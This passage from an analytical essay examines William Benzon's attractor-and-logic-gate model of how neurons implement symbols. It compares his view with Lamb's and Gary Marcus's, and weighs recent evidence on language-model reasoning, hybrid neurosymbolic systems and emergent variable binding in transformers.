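Lamb dealt with a similar problem in classifying cups. People generally call a drinking vessel a cup if it has two or three of several properties, such as being short, having a handle or coming with a saucer. He therefore allowed nodes to have intermediate thresholds and connections to have different strengths. If two properties out of three are enough, the green fruit qualifies as a lemon by its shape and taste, but also as a lime by its colour and taste. Different strengths can break the tie. If colour counts for 1, and shape and taste for 2 each, lemon scores 4 and lime scores 3,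 so the area settles on lemon.

That result is sensible, but the gate is now adding up weighted inputs, as a unit in any neural network does. An attractor landscape could do much the same without a gate, because an input that resembles a familiar one will often fall into the same basin. AND and OR then describe only the clear cases. Benzon's own wording shifted toward this view, from saying on 30 May 2022 that a relational network defines the interaction between areas to saying three weeks later that it can approximate it. If the gates are an approximation, they describe what a neural network does rather than adding a second mechanism. Hinton could accept that description and still doubt that the brain contains symbols.

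Representing two fruits at once is harder. With a lemon and a lime on the same table, the colour area would have to be in its yellow and green basins together, which the exclusive OR forbids. Attention could move from one fruit to the other, but then the brain has to keep track of which colour went with which shape. Richard Hudson similarly objected that the networks in Lamb's theory don't provide for two tokens of the same type, such as two occurrences of one word. Lamb replied that the brain recruits a new node for each new concept, but has far too few neurons to do this for every sound and letter. He allowed that language might need temporary, reusable nodes. Symbolic programs avoid this problem by making as many copies of a symbol as they need. A theory of how neurons implement symbols has to explain how neurons achieve the same result, and Benzon's summary does not explain this.

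### Words, inner speech and thinking

No gate covers the green fruit, but the phrase "green, oval and sour" still describes it. In Benzon's model, each of these words can lead to its own basin, so a string of words can form a combination that is new to the network. This helps explain why he thinks symbolic computation begins with language.

In *Attractor nets, from basic vertebrates to humans* (2021), Benzon concludes that animals needed such a network of gates before language, as soon as they had to coordinate their senses with their movements. An animal finding its way keeps meeting things that should change what it does next. His 2011 notes sketch a simple animal whose nervous system has at least four partitions, for sensing the outside world, acting on it, sensing the body's interior and regulating it.

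Language adds new areas for the sounds and forms of words. A word form is a basin in this linguistic network, and when it is coupled to a basin in the older, general network, the pair is a symbol. Benzon says that words "index" the general network, much as a book's index points to its pages. The coupling gives a physical location to what he later called adhesion, but it covers only words for physical things. Other words, including much of the vocabulary of science, law and philosophy, get their meaning through metaphor or, like "charity", through a definition in other words. Benzon writes, "It is not clear to me how we are to handle these forms."

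Benzon draws on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky to explain how people come to use the index on themselves. His example in *Vygotsky Tutorial (for Connected Courses)* (2014) is an adult who tells a small child to look at the bunny. The child's brain analyses the sounds and activates a plan for looking at a bunny. She recognises from the intonation that this is a command, so she carries out the plan. Later she says the words aloud to herself, and the sounds lead to the action by the same route. Eventually she can direct her own attention with silent speech.

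Benzon (2018), in *Some thoughts on lexemes, the dome, and inner speech*, finds it remarkable that something as private as inner speech starts as a circuit through the outside world. He cites an experiment in which Thomas Whitford and colleagues asked people to produce a speech sound silently at the moment they heard one. The inner sound weakened the brain's response to the heard one, but only when the two matched. This is good evidence that inner speech works partly like speaking aloud. The experiment didn't test whether inner speech also steers attention and builds ideas, as Benzon's model requires.

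Thinking, in the everyday sense, is then the use of words to move through the general network, to add new attractors or build new patterns out of attractors. Someone who often thinks about unripe lemons might in time acquire a basin for them. In 2021 Benzon described thinking as taking "arbitrary" walks through cognition. Because one word can lead to the next, a person using words isn't limited to thinking about what is in front of them. This definition predates ChatGPT and is much more specific than the ordinary concept of thinking that he set aside in January 2023.

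Lamb agreed with Benzon about inner speech but urged caution with the word "thinking", which some people would also apply to meditating or listening appreciatively to music. *Inner Speech* (Fernyhough, 2026) describes inner speech as a silent conversation with the self "that many people report", so some people may not have it. If they can still think, Benzon's definition has to allow for using words as an index without hearing them in the mind.

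### Benzon's definitions of mind

The primer ends by defining several kinds of mind. A mind needs a neural network with many loosely separated areas, whose attractors form a landscape, and a relational network of logic gates that connects those attractors. An *indexed* mind has a general network and an adjacent indexing network that links recursively to it. An animal without language can therefore have a mind, and a person has an indexed one. A *natural* mind runs on the nervous system of a living animal, and an *artificial* mind runs on inanimate matter that people have engineered to be a mind. An artificial mind becomes *autonomous* when it can pay for its own computing power with the services it provides.

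In *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate scaling* (2022), Benzon says these definitions let him discuss artificial minds as "mechanisms, not magic", and that he no longer needs a definition of artificial intelligence. He describes the definition of mind as neutral about what a mind is made of, but it is far from neutral about design. A silicon mind is possible only if it has basins and gates, and a machine that did everything people can do by some other means wouldn't count. A language model trained only on text would have, at best, the indexing half of an indexed mind. The definition of autonomy is odder, because it concerns a system's income. A program that earned enough to pay for its computers could count as autonomous even if it did only what its customers asked.

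Benzon regards all the definitions as provisional and says they may be useful without being correct.

### What the model lacks, and what neuroscience has found

Benzon calls his method "speculative engineering" and compares the notation to Lego pieces for a mind. He doesn't expect his constructions to be right, only coherent enough to lead to better ones. The model largely meets this modest aim. Its rules are definite enough that a toy example with three fruits shows where they break down, whereas most accounts of symbols "emerging" from neurons are too vague to test this way.

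The model is still a notation, not yet a working theory. The fourteen statements include no learning rule, so they don't explain how the gate for lemon forms or how thinking adds an attractor. Benzon says he has nothing to say about the equations that govern activity within an area. His summary describes no program that runs the model and gives no quantitative prediction that an experiment could contradict.

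Lamb outlines a learning rule. A connection gets stronger when it helps to activate the node it leads to, and that node's threshold then rises so that the stronger inputs don't set it off too easily. He assumes that the brain starts with far more weak connections than it will ever use, and that learning selects among them. If yellow, oval and sour often occur together, a spare node with weak connections to all three will become the node for lemon. Benzon can't simply adopt this rule, because his attractors belong to a whole patch of neurons, and strengthening some of the connections in a patch to create one basin can shift or destroy others.

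Benzon believes his diagrams have "fairly direct empirical implications" because they are abstract sketches of the cortex, though he had not matched the areas in them to real anatomy. The evidence for attractors is much better than the evidence for gates. Neuroscientists have rigorously identified attractor dynamics in several brain systems, including the one that tracks which way an animal's head is facing. That attractor is a continuous ring of states, because an animal can face in any direction, whereas Benzon's exclusive OR requires separate basins.

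Other work looks for attractors in the brain as a whole. Spisak (2025), in *High-level information integration in the brain via large-scale attractor dynamics*, proposes a theory in which large-scale brain activity moves along trajectories around attractors, and these movements correspond to computations. Englert and colleagues, in *Functional connectivity-based attractor dynamics of the human brain*, model the flow of activity between brain regions to reveal attractor states at rest, during tasks and in disease. In such models, an attractor is a pattern across many regions. Benzon gives each area its own attractor landscape and puts the logic between areas, so the existence of whole-brain attractors would not confirm his arrangement.

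Neural field models, which run as programs, come closer to what he has in mind. They connect nodes for concepts such as "red" and "above" to maps of visual space, which receive input from a visual sensor. These connections give the concepts their perceptual meaning. The models can also represent a red object above a green one, using the maps to guide attention to objects in the scene. The fruit network can't handle two objects of different colours.

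## Where Benzon and Gary Marcus agree and differ, and what the evidence shows

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since the early 1990s for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbolic structures or procedures. Benzon agrees that AI needs symbols, but the two disagree about where symbols come from and write about language models in very different ways.

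### Marcus's case for operations over variables

Marcus's standard example, described in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), is a small neural network trained to output whatever binary number it receives. All the training numbers were even, so they all ended in 0. The network correctly copied even numbers it had never seen, such as 1110, but when given 1111, it output 1110. A person sees the rule f(x) = x after a few examples and applies it to every digit.

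An ordinary computer program doesn't have this problem, because it works with variables. In y = x + 2, the variable x can be bound to any number, and the addition works the same way whether or not anyone has tried that number. Marcus calls this symbol manipulation, and it requires variables, instances, bindings between the two, and operations. He thinks networks do well on cases close to their training examples and become unreliable further away. He tells Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'* that language models approximate the function of how people use language, which is not the same as learning it.

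Marcus also thinks people have this machinery very early in life. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants strings of syllables with the pattern ABB, such as "la ta ta". The infants recognised the pattern in new strings that shared no syllables with the old ones.

Symbol manipulation was only the first part of Marcus's 2020 proposal. He also wanted a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, ways of reasoning with it, and cognitive models, meaning internal records of what exists in a situation and how it changes. He compared these models to the state of a video game, which records where each character is and what it is carrying. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, kept no explicit record of this kind. Given a prompt in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, it gave the clothes' location as "at my mom's house".

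Marcus counts many successful systems as hybrids, including Google Search and AlphaGo, the Go program that combined neural networks with a search through a tree of possible moves. In April 2026 he added Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code had leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nested conditions. He calls this classical symbolic AI and a "massive vindication".

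That goes too far. The file shows that a lot of conventional code surrounds the model, as in most commercial software, but counting branches doesn't show how much of the agent's skill comes from that code. To find out, someone would have to run the same code with a weaker model, and the same model with simpler code. In a footnote to *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) mention that people may disagree over whether adding a Python interpreter makes a system neurosymbolic in the way that adding a logic solver does, but they don't pursue the question. It deserves more discussion, because if any program wrapped around a language model makes a hybrid, the claim that progress requires hybrids is nearly impossible to refute.

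### Built in, or built out of neurons

In July 2020 Benzon noted that Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had a start-up, Robust AI, based on the idea of adding some old-school symbolic computing to current methods. "I think they're right," he wrote. In December 2023 he regretted that the field was not pursuing the research directions Marcus recommended.

Benzon discussed Marcus at more length in *Gary Marcus and Our Innate Linguistic Capacity* (2022), which he wrote just after finishing his primer on relational networks. He agrees there that a device needs symbolic processing to match human abstract thought. But he thinks neural networks, not symbolic processing, are "primitive", and that symbols are implemented in those networks.

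Marcus had already allowed for Benzon's arrangement, although this looks like a disagreement about architecture. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), he says that one aim of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) was to show that neurons could serve as the elements of symbol manipulation. He distinguishes "implementational" networks, which have mechanisms that correspond to operations over variables, from "eliminative" ones, which have none. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he adds that a network that learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid, because how a system arose is separate from how it works. Benzon clearly means his own model to be implementational, although neither he nor Marcus has classified it.

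Benzon and Marcus differ over what a child starts with. Marcus suggested in 2001 that children have the machinery of symbol manipulation before any experience of the outside world, though he has always allowed that they might learn it. Benzon wrote "It makes my head hurt" when he gave up trying to follow the evidence about development in that chapter.

In the same post he instead offers a thought experiment, which starts from attempts to teach chimpanzees language. Keith and Cathy Hayes raised a chimpanzee at home from 1947 to 1954 and failed to teach her to speak. In the late 1960s Allen and Beatrice Gardner tried sign language with another chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 85 signs within three years. Both animals were the same species, and only the demands of their surroundings differed. Benzon then imagines friendly aliens who land among very clever apes on the African savannah, teach them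 to talk, sing and tell stories, and leave after thirty years. The apes pass these skills on to their young. Their genes haven't changed, so their brains must already have had the capacity for language, and the aliens only activated it.

Benzon concludes that a child surrounded by attentive speakers may not need a special device for acquiring language. He compares looking for one to looking for a car's acceleration subsystem, when everything in the car that has mass affects how it accelerates. But much of Marcus's position is compatible with Benzon's story about the apes. In the 2022 essay, Marcus says that either symbol manipulation is innate or something else is innate that makes it possible to acquire symbol manipulation. Benzon's apes fit the second possibility well.

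Their deeper difference is in what each means by a symbol. Benzon defines a symbol as a word form coupled to a concept, while Marcus thinks symbols matter because operations can apply to whatever a variable stands for. A network could have every symbol that Benzon describes and still be unable to perform the operations on variables that Marcus requires.

For example, a relational network doing the infants' task might have one area for the second syllable it hears and another for the third. To recognise ABB, it would need an AND gate for "ta" followed by "ta", another for "di" followed by "di", and so on. It would have no such gate for a new syllable. The network needs a way to register "the same as the last one, whatever that was", which AND and OR gates over a fixed set of basins don't provide. Benzon could add a mechanism for comparing two areas, but that would mean adding the variables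 that Marcus has asked for all along.

### The ship and the whale

Marcus and his frequent co-author Ernest Davis look for questions that language models get wrong. "Ernie and I like to break things," Marcus writes in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. In one example, the prompt said that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen.

Benzon, by contrast, set out in 2020 to explain why models like GPT-3 worked as well as they did. Two years later Scott Aaronson described two camps that accepted the same facts about GPT-3. Both said that it was astonishing and that it only predicted text, but the first emphasized the text prediction and the second emphasized how astonishing it was. Benzon put himself in the second camp, which also said that GPT-3 had refuted confident predictions of failure. Marcus took no part in that exchange, but his essays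 usually end with the models' failures.

Lists of tasks that language models fail go out of date. According to the LessWrong discussion under *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Marcus published a set of easy problems in January 2020 that GPT-2 got wrong, and two years later GPT-3 could solve most of them. He then drew up fifteen more problems. Marcus accepts that the models improve and asks what it means that people can still break them, which is a reasonable question as long as the new failures resemble the old ones. Benzon's explanation of fluency, that models recover the relations among concepts from text, has lasted better, partly because it doesn't predict which tasks a model will fail.

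Benzon objects that the people who build the models know little about human language and thought. In December 2023 he compared investing in AI to buying shares in a whaling voyage whose captain knows all about ships and little about whales. He recalls that a large American project on speech understanding in the 1970s employed specialists in perception and cognition as well as computer scientists. Later statistical methods let engineers build language systems without knowing much about language.

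He returned to the comparison in *ChatGPT critiques benchmarks as a measure of LLM performance* (2025), where the crew finds no whales and responds by improving the ship. He was criticizing benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to measure progress. These tests start from a definite question, and he thinks much of the hard work comes before that. For example, he had watched *Jaws* and its first sequel, wondered why the shark hunter Quint had to die, and only then thought of applying René Girard's theory of sacrifice. Marcus also has a test involving films, in which a system would watch a new one and explain why the characters acted as they did or why a line is funny. That is harder than most benchmarks, but Marcus would still be supplying the questions.

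The 2025 post doesn't mention Marcus, and its complaint hardly applies to him, since he has spent decades studying how children acquire language. It applies better to the companies, although their many successes since 2023 are a problem for the whaling analogy.

### Puzzles, robots and proofs

Benzon and Marcus both claim that neural networks alone lack systematic reasoning. That claim mixes three separate questions: how well a model reasons, whether it needs an external symbolic tool such as a proof checker, and whether it forms something like symbols within its own layers.

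Marcus's favourite evidence about how well models reason comes from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave four puzzles, in steadily larger versions, to models that write out long chains of steps before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks and failed completely with more. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus takes this as proof that even the newest models of the time could not reason reliably beyond their training.

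A sudden collapse is less telling than it looks. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its slips are independent, it completes the puzzle with probability

P = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With p = 0.999, it solves seven disks (127 moves) about 88% of the time, ten disks (1,023 moves) about 36% of the time, and fifteen disks (32,767 moves) practically never. A small error rate is therefore enough to produce the collapse, even though the method stays the same.

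Length can't explain all of the study's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the tower with five disks almost every time, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed at a puzzle about ferrying three pairs of people across a river, which takes only 11. The tower is much more common in textbooks and on the web, which supports Marcus's view that success depended on how familiar the problem was.

The most widely circulated reply was a short paper about "the illusion of the illusion". Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses it as an error-ridden joke written by an AI. Some of its points were still good. It correctly noted that the larger river crossings were impossible, since six pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The paper also reported that models could write a short program to solve the tower when asked for one instead of a list of moves.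 A program that works for any number of disks expresses the general rule, though a model may have remembered the program.

Marcus's newer evidence is a February 2026 paper from Tufts University by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, who tested robots on a version of the Tower of Hanoi. They compared vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, with a hybrid that used neural networks to recognise patterns and a symbolic planner to work out the moves. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best of the other models 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both of the others failed. The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy.

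These large differences are good evidence for using planners in robots that have to follow strict rules. They are weaker evidence on whether neural networks can generalise. Three blocks take at least 7 moves and four take at least 15, so a robot that succeeds 34% of the time with three blocks, and is equally likely to fail at each move, would succeed only about 10% of the time with four. The drop to zero is therefore not much worse than we would expect from the robot's errors on three blocks. Marcus himself points out that the hybrid was built for this purpose, whereas he would like a general system that works out what each situation needs.

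Mathematics is a much harder test, and one result there goes against Marcus. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. The model's training text can't have contained the disproof, because the conjecture was still open, and a proof fails if one essential step is wrong. So at least in mathematics, a model can reason well beyond its training examples.

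Marcus has a better case on outside tools. Belle and Marcus count Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as a hybrid because it works with Lean, a symbolic proof assistant. Such a checker catches errors that a person might miss in thousands of lines, and it lets a system discard bad attempts without waiting for a mathematician. But it only accepts or rejects steps, and something else has to propose them. People, not a program, verified the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. So the evidence gives more support to Marcus's advice that engineers use symbolic tools where exactness matters than to his and Belle's claim that a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable".

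Some leading researchers reject even the advice to join symbols to neural networks. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, who says that adding a more hand-made symbolic element is "probably a mistake", and Yann LeCun, who has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The Tufts robot and AlphaProof show that symbols and networks can at least work side by side. Sutton's objection is a prediction about what will succeed over decades, so a few good hybrids can't settle it. Benzon gains little from this part of the debate, because adding a planner or a proof checker to a network doesn't explain how a brain makes symbols out of neurons.

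### Symbols inside trained networks

Benzon asks whether symbols can arise within a network, and researchers can now investigate this by tracing what a trained model computes. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues (2025) used much the same patterns as Marcus's experiment with infants. They gave language models a few strings of the form ABA or ABB and had them complete a new one. They then intervened on the models' attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

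They found three stages. In the early layers, some heads convert each item into an abstract variable according to its relation to the others, such as "same as the first". Heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next. In the later layers, other heads look up the item that the variable stands for and output it. Nobody had built in this mechanism, which the gates in Benzon's notation could not supply.

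In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) describe how such a mechanism developed in a small network. They trained it on simple programs in which one variable takes its value from another, in chains up to four steps long, mixed with irrelevant chains. At first the network answered at random. Then it learned a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program. Finally it learned to follow the chains properly, using its internal activity as a memory to store and retrieve values.

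Both studies used narrow tasks, so they don't establish that models rely on variables in everything they do. But they are direct evidence for Benzon's general claim that a neural network can implement symbolic processes. In 2022, Marcus distinguished systems that have symbol manipulation from the start, systems that can acquire it, and systems that can't, and he thought current networks appeared to belong to the last group. The studies count against that view because they show that at least some of these networks can acquire it. Marcus could fairly answer that the networks succeed because they have learned operations over variables, which is what he said success would require.

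People's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly has been some of the strongest evidence that the mind is symbolic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that these abilities no longer show that the mind's own processes are symbolic, because modern neural networks have similar ones. Neither Benzon nor Marcus would like that conclusion. The paper adds that the networks typically learn from data that symbolic systems produced. Training on millions of computer programs and mathematical proofs, for example, makes it much easier for a model to learn to use variables.

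That help fits Benzon's belief that symbolic thought begins with language. The findings fit the details of his model less well, because the researchers found attention heads that pass information between positions in a text, whereas he describes patches of cortex that settle into basins. The models also formed their variables from text, without the links to perception that Benzon's account of meaning requires. They can evidently learn that the third item must match the second without learning what either item is.
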